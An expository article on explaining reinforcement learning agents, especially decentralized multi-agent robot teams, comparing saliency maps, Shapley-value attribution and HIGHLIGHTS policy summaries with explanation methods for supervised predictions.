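# Explaining reinforcement learning agents in distributed multi-agent systems, and how this differs from explaining supervised predictions

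## Reinforcement learning agents, distributed teams and what there is to explain

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act over many steps. After each action, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. A reinforcement learning agent isn't given the right action and has to find out which actions lead to reward, which sometimes comes much later. What it learns is usually stored in a neural network, as numerical weights that don't show why the agent chose an action. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to give people a usable account of these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. Boggess (2025) points out in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*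 that most work in the field deals with a single agent. Teams of agents are harder to explain, particularly when the members run on separate machines or robots and each sees only part of what is going on.

### A single agent

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. One run of the task is called an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory.

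Training aims at a high return. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step t onward, and later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

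Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that has to return to base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of reaching the base (+10) or falling off a cliff (−10). It can also take a longer road past two sites. Each of the first two legs of that road gives a reward of −1, or −3 if the rover gets stuck for good, which happens with probability 0.1 on the first leg and 0.2 on the second. With γ = 0.95, the slope has a Q-value of 0 and the long road has a Q-value of 4.1 if the rover acts optimally afterwards, so the best policy takes the long road. These two values are enough to choose the route, but nobody could tell from them that the slope has a cliff.

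### A team in which each agent has its own view

For teams that share a goal, Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. There is still one true state, but the agents do not see it directly. At each step every agent gets an observation of its own and picks an action of its own. The next state depends on all the actions together, and the team earns one joint reward. (Agents with separate or opposing rewards need a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game.)

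A single observation often tells an agent too little, so its policy generally works on its history hᵢ, everything it has observed and done so far. The joint policy is all the agents' policies taken together. Since each agent acts on its own history alone, the probabilities multiply:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

The example from here on is a small search-and-rescue team. Robot 1 clears a doorway (task A) and robot 2 puts out a fire (task B). Once both tasks are done, the two robots lift a beam off a casualty (task C), which needs both of them. Robot 3 searches another wing by itself (task D). Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) motivate their method in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* with a similar mission, in which an explainer program supports a human operator in the field.

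Suppose the operator wants to know why robot 2 turned away from the fire. The explainer needs the robot's full local record, or a copy of the network's internal memory at that moment, because the policy used the whole history and not just the last camera image. The explainer may also lack the rewards. Amato notes that agents do not use rewards to choose their actions; the training algorithm uses them to judge policies, and a trained team can run without any. A robot in the field therefore logs rewards only if somebody has set it up to do so. This matters in practice because the method of Boggess and colleagues infers which tasks a robot has completed from reward signals and changes of state.

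### Two meanings of "distributed"

Engineers also call a system distributed when many processors train one agent. Albrecht and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. In synchronous data collection, one policy acts in many copies of the environment at once and waits at each step until every copy has finished. In asynchronous training, each thread has its own copy of the agent, computes an update from its own experience and sends it to a central copy, which then passes the new parameters back to all the threads. Such set-ups can use thousands of threads on a computing cluster, but they produce a single policy, so methods for explaining a single agent apply unchanged.

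The other meaning, the one that matters here, is that several agents each act on their own observations during the task. The problem would be much the same if the three robots ran identical copies of one network (parameter sharing), because each copy would still work from a different history and without the others' input.

### Three regimes, and what an explainer can get hold of

Researchers sort multi-agent methods by what information is available in training and what is available when the agents act. Three combinations are in use.

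In centralized training and execution, a single controller receives every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. Formally, this is a single-agent problem with a very large set of actions. Ten robots with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. The controller also needs fast and reliable communication with the agents. Albrecht and colleagues doubt, for instance, that cars could exchange all their camera and sensor data in real time.

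Centralized training with decentralized execution is the most common regime, according to Amato. During training, the algorithm can use any available information, including the other agents' policies and the true state inside a simulator. Many methods train a central critic, a network that estimates the return from this joint information to guide the training of each agent's policy. After training, the agents no longer need the critic, and each acts on its local history.

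When both training and execution are decentralized, each agent learns alone. In the simplest version, it treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. Traders in a financial market are in roughly this position.

The table sets out what this means for someone who has to explain the result.

| Regime | What there is to explain | Available from training | Available from a run |
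|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized training and execution | One joint policy | Value estimates for the whole team | One log of all observations and actions, in step order |
| Centralized training, decentralized execution | One policy per agent | Often a central critic; sometimes the true state, in a simulator | A local log per agent; perhaps no common clock |
| Decentralized training and execution | One policy per agent | At most, value estimates from each agent's own point of view | A local log per agent; perhaps no common clock |

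Some of these entries are less useful than they appear. Even a central controller may have only all the observations and not the true state, because three robots can all miss the same casualty. A critic helps only if somebody has kept it. Its input is joint information, so the explainer must first collect the histories of all the robots (or the state) and align them in time, which the deployed team does not need to do.

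Time is the least obvious difficulty. In the Dec-POMDP, all agents choose their actions in parallel, step by step, so the model has a common clock. Boggess and colleagues instead let agents act asynchronously, with each recording only its own trajectory. In the rescue example, this leaves three records of completed tasks: A then C, B then C, and D. The first two robots did C together, so A and B both came before C. The logs don't show whether A or B came first, or when D happened, so eight different orders of the four tasks are possible.

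Merging such logs carelessly can give an incomplete picture or, as Boggess warns, show behaviour that does not exist. If robot 3's clock runs ten minutes slow, the merged log may put the end of D just before C when D really ended after C, and the operator may conclude that robots 1 and 2 were waiting for robot 3. Boggess and colleagues avoid this by using Hasse diagrams, which show only the orderings that the logs establish.

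Under any regime, a developer who still has the simulator can also use rollouts, which are simulated runs of the policies from a chosen starting point. Rollouts already include the full state and a common clock. They show what the team tends to do, but finding out what it actually did in the building this morning requires collecting the logs.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one decision, such as robot 2 turning away from the fire. A global explanation covers a policy's overall behaviour. Saulières prefers to sort methods by their target, which can be a single action, a sequence of interactions or the entire policy. Including sequences is important because many questions about agents concern a stretch of one episode.

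People can read some policies directly, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Other policies need a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training. Model-specific post-hoc methods depend on a particular type of policy and may need access to its internals. Model-agnostic methods treat the agent as a black box and work from its behaviour, so they may be the only option for a team with robots from several makers.

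Feature attribution scores each input feature by how much it influenced an output. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed situation in which the model would have chosen differently, whereas a counterfactual outcome is what would have happened in a recorded episode if a given action had been different. Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the policy does, as opposed to how convincing it sounds. Several of the best-known explanation tools were first developed for classifiers, which make one prediction at a time, and they suit agents that act over many steps less well.

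### Who asks, and what they ask

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system: those who create it, operate it, make decisions with its help, are subject to those decisions, have their data in it, or examine it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) takes up a four-way split into developers, users, deployers and affected parties, which is close to the categories of the European Union's AI Act. For a robot team, three roles are mostly enough. The developer wants to find faults in the policies. The operator has to decide within a minute where to send help. The affected person, here the casualty under the beam or a relative, may want to know afterwards why help came late, and an accident investigator may ask on their behalf.

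These people want different things from an explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists five purposes, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying its decisions and exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it. Winning acceptance can conflict with exposing faulty reasoning, because an explanation that makes the operator comfortable with robot 2 may also hide the robot's mistake.

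In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. Only 9.8% asked why the robot did something, while the largest group, 21.4%, asked for details of what it had done. Participants rated questions about how the robot would cope with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure that it acts correctly as the most important to answer, and why-questions came second from bottom. People new to robots asked more about simple facts. However, the study covered only robots in homes, and only two of the fifteen videos showed more than one robot.

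Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, studied a case closer to the rescue team. They gave 26 swarm robotics experts a scenario in which drones look for survivors after a hurricane, and asked them what they would want to know when the swarm stopped without warning or overlooked casualties. The experts asked most often about agreement, such as how much of the swarm held the same view. They also asked why one cluster of drones was better for a task than another, what would happen if a different cluster took it, and whether the drones were in sync. The study deliberately excluded teams whose members have their own explicit goals and plans, so the emphasis on agreement may not carry over to three robots with separate jobs, though the questions about who does what surely do.

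Put to the rescue team, the operator's questions might run like this:

- Which robots did C, and had B been finished by then?
- When do robots 1 and 2 do C?
- Why don't robots 1 and 2 do C when only A is complete?
- What do the robots do after C?
- What would robot 1 have had to observe to go and help robot 3?
- What if robot 3 had done B in place of robot 2?
- How much did robot 3 contribute to the result?
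- If robot 2 breaks down, what happens to the others?

Logs from the one mission can answer the first question if they cover both robots. The next three are about habits, so answering them requires records of many episodes, real or simulated. To answer the question about what robot 1 would have had to observe, the explainer must be able to feed altered observations to robot 1's policy and see which action it outputs. The remaining questions are about things that did not happen, and answering them usually requires a simulator or some other model of the environment. An explainer without the necessary material may still give a fluent answer. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without the robot's logs might make one up.

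Even good logs may arrive late. The swarm experts told Naiseh and colleagues that limited bandwidth and poor conditions make it hard to give explanations that are both complete and accurate about the swarm's current state. One expert thought it might be better to show the operator nothing than an outdated explanation.

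## How explaining a policy differs from explaining a prediction

At any single step, a policy network works like a classifier. It takes in numbers, such as a camera image or a list of distances, and outputs one choice from a fixed list. Explanation tools written for classifiers therefore run on it unchanged. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the lack of transparency in both supervised and reinforcement learning to the black-box model between input and output.

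The tools discussed most often are LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each input feature, here the average change in the output when that feature's value becomes known. A saliency map colours each part of an image by its influence on the output. Some programs make the map by blurring or covering one patch at a time and measuring how the output changes, which requires only the ability to run the model. Others compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel, which requires access to the network's internals.

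To do this for robot 2 in the rescue team, a developer needs only the robot's policy, a sample of ordinary inputs and whatever went into the network at the moment in question, including its internal memory. The developer doesn't need any data from robots 1 and 3. The result might be that the heat reading counted most towards turning away from the fire.

Even at this level, policies are a little harder to explain than classifiers. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that similar-looking states often call for different actions and may be far apart in time. For example, a doorway looks much the same to a robot about to search a room and to one that has just finished, but the two robots need to act differently.

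### The key, the lock and the ice

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the larger differences with a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. The agent has to pick up a key of any colour, carry it to the lock of the same colour and open it. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. Suppose the agent moves right and a user asks why. At least three answers would be sensible besides a score for each thing on the board: the agent picked up the blue key earlier, the blue lock is in that direction, or the agent favours speed over safety and so takes the icy route.

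Supervised learning usually treats its examples as independent of one another, but an agent's current state, such as the square it is on and the key it holds, results from its own earlier moves. If the state records which key the agent holds, the policy needs no memory, and SHAP can give "holding the blue key" a high score. But explaining how the agent came to have the blue key and not a red one requires the trajectory. A robot that sees only part of its surroundings is harder to explain because its policy uses its history as input. With 20 readings per step, an explanation of step 300 has to consider up to 6,000 past and present readings.

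An action can also be explained by where it leads. Moving right makes sense because of a lock that the agent will reach many moves later. The agent learned to do this in training, where moves towards the matching lock led to reward and the algorithm made such moves more likely. Since a later event cannot cause an earlier action, "It is going to the blue lock" is a claim about where the policy tends to end up from the current square. Rollouts can test this claim. If 95 of 100 simulated runs from that square end at the blue lock, the explanation is a good one. Scores for the features of the square can't show where the policy tends to end up.

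An explanation of a supervised prediction refers to input features and model parameters. Gajcin and Dusparic want explanations of an agent to be able to refer to plans, goals and unexpected events as well. For example, someone who doesn't know that the agent's objectives put speed above safety will find its choice of the icy route reckless or wrong.

To explain a supervised prediction, LIME and many counterfactual methods use the training set to work out what a realistic input looks like. A reinforcement learning agent has no natural equivalent of that training set, since it usually gathers experience while it learns, under a policy that keeps changing.

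The lack of independent examples also affects methods that trace a model's output to the training examples responsible for it. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) instead trace behaviour to pieces of trajectories. They work with agents that balance two objectives, such as a simulated running robot that should be fast but use little energy. For each of three weightings of the objectives, they record 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, cut the records into pieces of 20 steps and group similar pieces into clusters. They then train one policy on all the pieces and, for each cluster, another policy on all the pieces outside it. If removing a cluster (long leaps, say) improves the energy score and worsens the speed score, that behaviour matters to the trade-off. The method needs a training run for every cluster, and it compares smaller imitations of the agent rather than the agent itself.

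### Five causes of behaviour

What else might an explanation mention, if features are not enough? Dazeley and colleagues start from a psychological model of how people explain one another's behaviour, and adapt it to agents. They arrive at five causes. Here they are with possible reasons why robot 2 turned away from the fire:

- Perception is what the agent makes of its situation, from raw readings to beliefs about what it can't observe. The robot's heat sensor gave a low reading.
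- Goals are the objectives or subgoals that the agent is pursuing. The robot had moved on from the fire to the beam.
- Disposition is a temporary internal condition, such as a changed parameter or a crossed safety threshold. The robot's battery had fallen below its reserve level.
- Events are things outside the agent's control, such as a slipping wheel or another actor's move. Debris had blocked the way.
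- Expectations are the social and cultural rules that apply to the agent. Robots had to give way to firefighters.

Gajcin and Dusparic take over all five as things that a counterfactual explanation could vary.

Not every agent has all five. Dazeley and colleagues also give a simplified version of their framework for the ordinary case of one preset goal, which includes only perception, action and outcome. Most existing methods fit this smaller version. If robot 2 runs a single network trained on a single reward, it may have no component that stores a current goal. "It switched goals" can still be a fair summary of a pattern in its behaviour, but someone has to show that the pattern exists.

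### Saliency maps and the tunnel in the wall

Researchers had an early chance to check such summaries on Atari games. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used saliency maps to study what strong agents attend to, whether they act for the right reasons and how they change during training. The best-known case is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good agents open a tunnel through the wall at one point, and the ball then scores quickly by bouncing around behind the wall. The maps highlighted the area around the tunnel, so it was natural to conclude that the agents had learned to aim at it.

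Some solid evidence supported the saliency maps. According to Gajcin and Dusparic, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the screen that indicated an expert's most likely move. An agent trained with these hints played well, and its saliency map showed that it relied on them. The researchers had added the hints themselves, so they knew what the map should show.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about reinforcement learning agents. All 46 equated the bright areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

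To test claims of this kind, Atrey and colleagues used versions of the games in which a researcher can set the positions of objects and let the game draw the screen. Blurring a patch of the picture instead produces a screen that the game would never draw, so the network's response to it may mean little. They also rewrote each claim in the form "this object is salient, so the agent has learned this concept, which leads to this behaviour". They tried three kinds of saliency map.

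In Breakout, researchers slid the whole brick pattern sideways. A network that had learned to aim at tunnels should respond about equally to a tunnel in any position. Instead, the tunnel's salience weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original salience pattern.

The other tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, reset it from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse by varying amounts, but the saliency maps stayed much the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in salience ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

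Across 1,000 frames of play, the brightness of enemies on the maps had no consistent relationship with their distance from the player, although closer enemies had also seemed brighter, as if the agent were watching for danger. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations between brightness and distance were between −0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses and shouldn't be treated as explanations. That seems right, although they tested only one type of agent on two games. Their results also don't show that the maps misrepresent the network, which may have responded to a tunnel on the right and hardly at all to one on the left. But a few frames in which the map highlights a tunnel don't establish that the agent aims at tunnels, which is a claim about its behaviour in general.

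The test is harder to run on a robot team. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with recurrent networks, because these have memory. The rescue robots have memory too, so if a developer moves the doorway halfway through a simulated mission, robot 1's memory still contains the old position. It is safer to change the building before the mission starts and rerun all three robots from the beginning, which requires the whole team's policies and a simulator.

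### An action, a result or a forecast

Later work on feature attribution clarified what the scores explain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) criticised earlier researchers who had simply run the SHAP package on a policy or on a value function, which estimates the return. Scores for a policy explain the choice of action and scores for a value function explain the estimate, but neither show whether a feature helps the agent do well.

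An example from Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, shows the difference. A self-driving car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and is marked 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and is marked 2 miles. The car follows the arrows. Each move loses the car 1 point and arriving earns it 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have been just as good because both routes are the same length. A wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

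In this example the arrow and the distance always get equal scores. The table gives the score of each one.

| What the score explains | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| The return that the car achieves | 0 | +2.5 |
| An estimate of the return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Without information from the sign, the car would turn right half the time. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to determine the turn, so the two features share credit for the remaining 0.5 probability. At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not its return. At the second, a car that ignored the sign would expect (9 − 1)/2 = 4 points, while one that used it would get 9, so the two features share credit for the 5-point difference. The sign affects the estimated return differently. An observer who knows only that the car is at one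 of the junctions would guess 8.5 points, and seeing the sign at the first junction lowers that estimate to 8.

The same arrow on the same sign can score 0.25, 0 or −0.25, and all three scores are correct. This confusion is less likely with a classifier's prediction, because the classifier doesn't model what happens afterwards.

Beechey and colleagues give a starker example from noughts and crosses, where an agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent has to block. Scores that explain the estimated return are zero for every square, because the estimate is a draw whatever the board looks like. When the scores explain the achieved return instead, the opponent's two marks score highest.

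A feature can also make an agent perform worse. Beechey and colleagues found this in a taxi game when the agent could see the passenger's destination before the pick-up. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting becomes more likely to drive to the destination with an empty car.

All these calculations need a rule for what the agent does when a feature is hidden. The SHAP package replaces the hidden feature with values drawn as if the features were independent. It might combine the right-pointing arrow with 2 miles, a sign that doesn't exist on this route, which is much the same problem as the blurred patch. Beechey and colleagues instead average over the states that the policy visits and that match the visible features. This also replaces the missing training set with the agent's own experience.

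Their rule can give credit to an input that the agent ignores. Suppose the car steers by the arrow alone. The distance still gets half the credit, because the two always go together on this route and either would be enough to predict the turn. If the calculation uses the fact that the car ignores distances, the arrow scores 0.5 and the distance 0. A developer who wants to know which sensor a robot could do without may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from their rule's scores, even though they are correct by their own definition. Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice of rule may depend on the user, and insist that anyone reading the scores has to understand that choice.

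Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, so the computation grows quickly. According to Beechey and colleagues, a small version of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states is about the largest problem that can be calculated exactly. It has 65,536 combinations of squares. Explaining the achieved return in every state would require evaluating a slightly different policy for each pairing of a state with a combination, more than 11 billion in all.

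In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) avoid this by training networks that output approximate scores for any state. The networks can keep learning as the agent's policy changes. They can also use records of earlier policies, though these records may contain few examples of what the agent would do with a feature hidden.

Experiments like those Atrey and colleagues ran are still needed. Although the scores now have an exact meaning, Beechey and colleagues warn that any hypothesis about why a feature received its score has to be tested. Their examples also use features that people can name, such as coordinates and squares on a board, whereas a robot's camera supplies thousands of pixels.

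### What teammates add

In a decentralized team, the reason for an action may lie with a robot that the acting robot can't see. Suppose robot 2 always leaves the fire after ten minutes because, in training, robot 1 had always cleared the doorway by then and was waiting at the beam. SHAP would give a high score to the time elapsed, accurately, since the network responds to it. It can't score robot 1, because nothing in robot 2's inputs refers to robot 1. To find the connection, somebody has to run robot 2 with a slower partner in training or simulation, or compare both robots' logs over many missions.

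When agents act independently, Dazeley and colleagues treat a teammate's action or message as an event that can change an agent's disposition and goals. This works well for messages and anything else robot 2 observes, but less well for a habit it acquired in training.

An explanation of one robot is valid only for a particular team, because the return that robot 2's features are supposed to explain also depends on what robots 1 and 3 do next. If the operator replaces robot 1 with a faster model, the scores for robot 2 can change even though its network has not. Even the explanation of a single action can change, because the averaging uses the situations that robot 2 usually meets, and it now meets them in different proportions.

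When robots share a reward, their separate explanations can count the same points twice. Suppose the doorway, the fire and the search of the other wing earn 1 point each and lifting the beam earns 5, for a total of 8. One version of Beechey and colleagues' method hides features throughout an episode, not just in one state. If robot 2 never puts out the fire when its readings are hidden, the team loses both the fire and the beam, so robot 2's features share 6 points. Hiding robot 1's readings loses the doorway and the beam, so its features also share 6 points, while robot 3's features account for 1. The three explanations add up to 13 points for a team that earned 8. Each is correct for one robot with the other two working normally, but the beam needs two robots and so counts twice. Dividing the 8 points fairly among the robots requires a separate calculation that treats the robots, rather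 than the features, as the players.

Two recent methods explain the behavior of each agent in a team. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) present PEIM, which records each agent's recent decisions and displays the features that influenced them. It is model-agnostic, so it works on teams that somebody else has trained. They tested it on battles between small groups of units in the game StarCraft II. The displays let them identify individual habits, such as fleeing and choosing targets, and joint tactics, such as staying together and concentrating fire on one enemy.

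The recent history is an improvement on a single frame. The joint tactics call for more caution because they are a person's interpretation of several units' records. Five units that each attack the weakest enemy in view will concentrate their fire without responding to one another. Influence scores for each unit's own features would look much the same whether or not the units were responding to one another. One could test for this by moving one unit in a simulator and checking whether the others change their targets.

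In *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) build the explanation into the network. They represent an agent's state and possible actions as vectors and link them through linear combinations that a person can inspect, instead of the usual opaque layers. They fitted this design to several existing multi-agent algorithms and report better performance in simulation than with the original networks. They also measured how sparse and how faithful the explanations were, and showed how to display them while the agents are running.

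This avoids a common weakness of post-hoc methods, which is that the explanation and the action come from different calculations. But a developer has to train the team with the new network, so the method can't explain robots that are already in the field. A readable link from robot 2's state to its action also covers only one robot and one step. It doesn't show what the action led to or how much of the result was due to robot 1.

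### Sequence or action?

Not all of this is specific to agents, since many supervised models also deal with sequences. A model that forecasts electricity demand from the last 48 hours also bases its output on past events, and its training examples overlap and depend on one another. A language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next.

We can separate the cases by changing one output in a record of the model at work and asking whether the later inputs could still be the same. For the demand forecast they could, as long as nobody acts on it, but for the robot they generally couldn't, because a different turn leads to a different room. A language model that only writes is in between, because its later inputs change only by the text it has added. Once it can search the web or make bookings, it gets back results that depend on what it did, so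 it is acting in the same sense as the robot.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *From Features to Actions*. They count a recurrent model as static if people judge it on a single prediction, and contrast it with language-model agents whose success depends on a whole run. On an ordinary classification task, SHAP and LIME gave stable rankings of the features, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two sets of agent tasks, one of them airline customer service, the same methods could show which general kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run.

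Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check each run's log against a list of requirements, such as choosing the right tool and keeping track of the current state of the task, without giving it the run's outcome. Losing track of the state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower probability of success. The comparison with SHAP and LIME is somewhat uneven, because the study applied those methods to summary measures of whole runs and not to the agent's individual choices. It still suggests that the difficulty of explaining agents comes from their acting over many steps, since the comparison doesn't depend on whether the agents learned from rewards.

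By this test, two of Gajcin and Dusparic's four differences come from acting. One is that reasons can lie in the future, since only a system whose outputs change what happens next can have consequences to aim for. The other is the difference between explaining an action and explaining a result. The remaining two, reasons in the past and examples that aren't independent, are features of sequences in general.

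Whether a system has to balance competing objectives depends more on its design than on whether it learns a policy or makes predictions. A bank can tune a fraud classifier to miss fewer frauds but raise more false alarms, while many agents have just one fixed reward.

Some reinforcement learning agents do have a fixed training set. The agents that Rajapakse and colleagues explain learned from a collection of recorded runs. Once such an agent is running, its actions still affect the inputs it receives, which may differ from anything in the collection. A supervised model's decisions can also affect later data. If a bank lends only to people its model approves, it never finds out whether the others would have repaid, so those outcomes are missing from the data used to train the next model.

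The table compares the two settings, with a further column for what a decentralized team adds.

| | Supervised prediction | One agent's policy | Added by a decentralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What there is to explain | One output for one input | An action, a stretch of behaviour, the return or an estimate of it | One agent's part in a joint result |
| Where the reasons may lie | Input features and model parameters; earlier inputs in a time series | Also earlier actions, later consequences, and goals or objectives if the design has them | Teammates' actions and messages, and their habits during training |
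| Effect of an output on later inputs | Usually none | Each action helps to determine the next state | All agents' actions do so together |
| Source of values for hidden features | The training set | States that the policy visits | Situations that the agent meets with these particular teammates |
| Data needed to explain one output or action | The model, the input and sample data | The policy, the state and a sample of visited states | The agent's full history or internal memory |
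| Data needed to explain the result | The correct answers, to measure accuracy | A simulator or a learned model of returns | All teammates' policies, run together |

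## Summaries of what one agent or a whole team does

An explanation of one action leaves out what the agent does the rest of the time. Before an operator sends robot 3 into a building alone, she would like to know how it usually behaves, but she can't watch a hundred missions to find out. Much of the footage would also be uneventful. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) mentions a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. A policy summary condenses the record, for instance by selecting a few stretches or grouping thousands of states into a handful.

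### Picking the moments to show

Amir and Amir compare their method to the videos that scouting agencies put together from an athlete's games. Their program, HIGHLIGHTS, selects states in which the choice of action matters most. It gives each state s an importance score:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum run over all the actions that the agent could take in s. Suppose robot 3 has these Q-values in two places:

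| | Empty corridor | Top of a stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| Go forward | 8.0 | −10.0 |
| Turn | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Wait | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Importance I(s) | 0.5 | 17.0 |

The robot loses half a point if it makes the worst choice in the corridor and 17 points if it makes the worst choice at the stairwell, so a summary with room for only one clip will show the stairwell.

The program runs the agent in simulation and computes the score at every step. It keeps a fixed number of clips and replaces the lowest-ranked one with a clip of any new state that scores higher. Amir and Amir simulated 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps, each ending ten steps after the important state. The surrounding steps are needed because a single frame shows little of an agent's behaviour. Separate images can give a fair idea of what an image classifier does, but a picture of robot 3 at the top of the stairs doesn't show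 whether it is about to turn round.

The most important states in a game are often alike, so the five clips may show five narrow escapes from the same ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one scores higher. This lets less important but different situations stay in the summary. The variant needs a measure of how similar two states are.

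To test the summaries, Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, after which they averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The clips from the start worked worst when the two agents differed most, probably because the best agent took more risks early on and looked as if it would soon be eaten. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was better than the basic version at helping people tell the two weakest agents apart, the hardest comparison.

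One weakness of the score, which Amir and Amir discuss, is that it depends on which actions are available. Suppose the manufacturer gives robot 3 an action that switches it off in mid-mission, with a Q-value of −10 everywhere. The corridor's importance rises from 0.5 to 18 and exceeds the stairwell's, although the robot would never switch itself off and so behaves as before. Comparing the best action with the second-best would avoid this, but the stairwell would then score only 0.5, because waiting there is nearly as good as turning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore defines importance differently from one environment to the next.

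The score also depends on the agent's own estimates. A badly trained robot that hasn't learned about the drop might give "go forward" a value of 6.8 at the stairwell. The stairwell's importance then falls to 0.5, so the summary leaves out the most dangerous place in the building, even though this robot is likely to fall there.

The clips also don't show how often each situation occurs. Robot 3 may spend nine tenths of its time in corridors and meet a stairwell once in twenty missions, but the operator couldn't learn this from the clips. Amir and Amir suggest that a summary should convey how likely each state is. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) proposes criteria beyond the gap in Q-values for choosing which moments to show.

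In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiply the gap by a second factor. One candidate is certainty, 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of actions and H is the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions, so an agent that always takes the same action in a state has a certainty of 1, and one that splits evenly between two of four actions has a certainty of 0.5. Another candidate is value, the estimated return from the state relative to that from the final state, which roughly measures how close the agent is to its goal.

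They tested these scores on runs of a simulated moon lander, recorded throughout its training, and ranked each run by its average score. The top five runs by the gap alone averaged 117 points, and all reached the 1,000-step limit without a proper landing. With certainty as the second factor, the top five averaged 121 points. With value as the second factor, they averaged 207 points and took 319 steps. On a simpler task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, the scores made little difference.

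This is good evidence that the plain gap can select poor runs, but a summary shouldn't always show the best runs. An operator who wants to know where robot 3 gets into trouble needs to see some failures, and a value factor ranks those lower. Clifford F and colleagues also note that the ranking is less useful for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all of the same quality.

Even well-chosen clips may not show how two agents differ. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent independently, so two agents that act alike in their most important states can get similar summaries even if one is much better overall.

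HIGHLIGHTS requires the policy, a simulator or recorded runs, and a Q-value for every available action in every state visited. Many training methods don't produce these Q-values, because their critic estimates only the return from a state. The method suits teams less well than single agents. In a team of three robots, each robot's highlights would come from different moments, so the clips wouldn't show how the robots work together. Scoring joint actions instead would take 125 Q-values per state if each robot had five actions. The lowest of the 125 would usually belong to an absurd combination, which makes the problem with the off switch worse.

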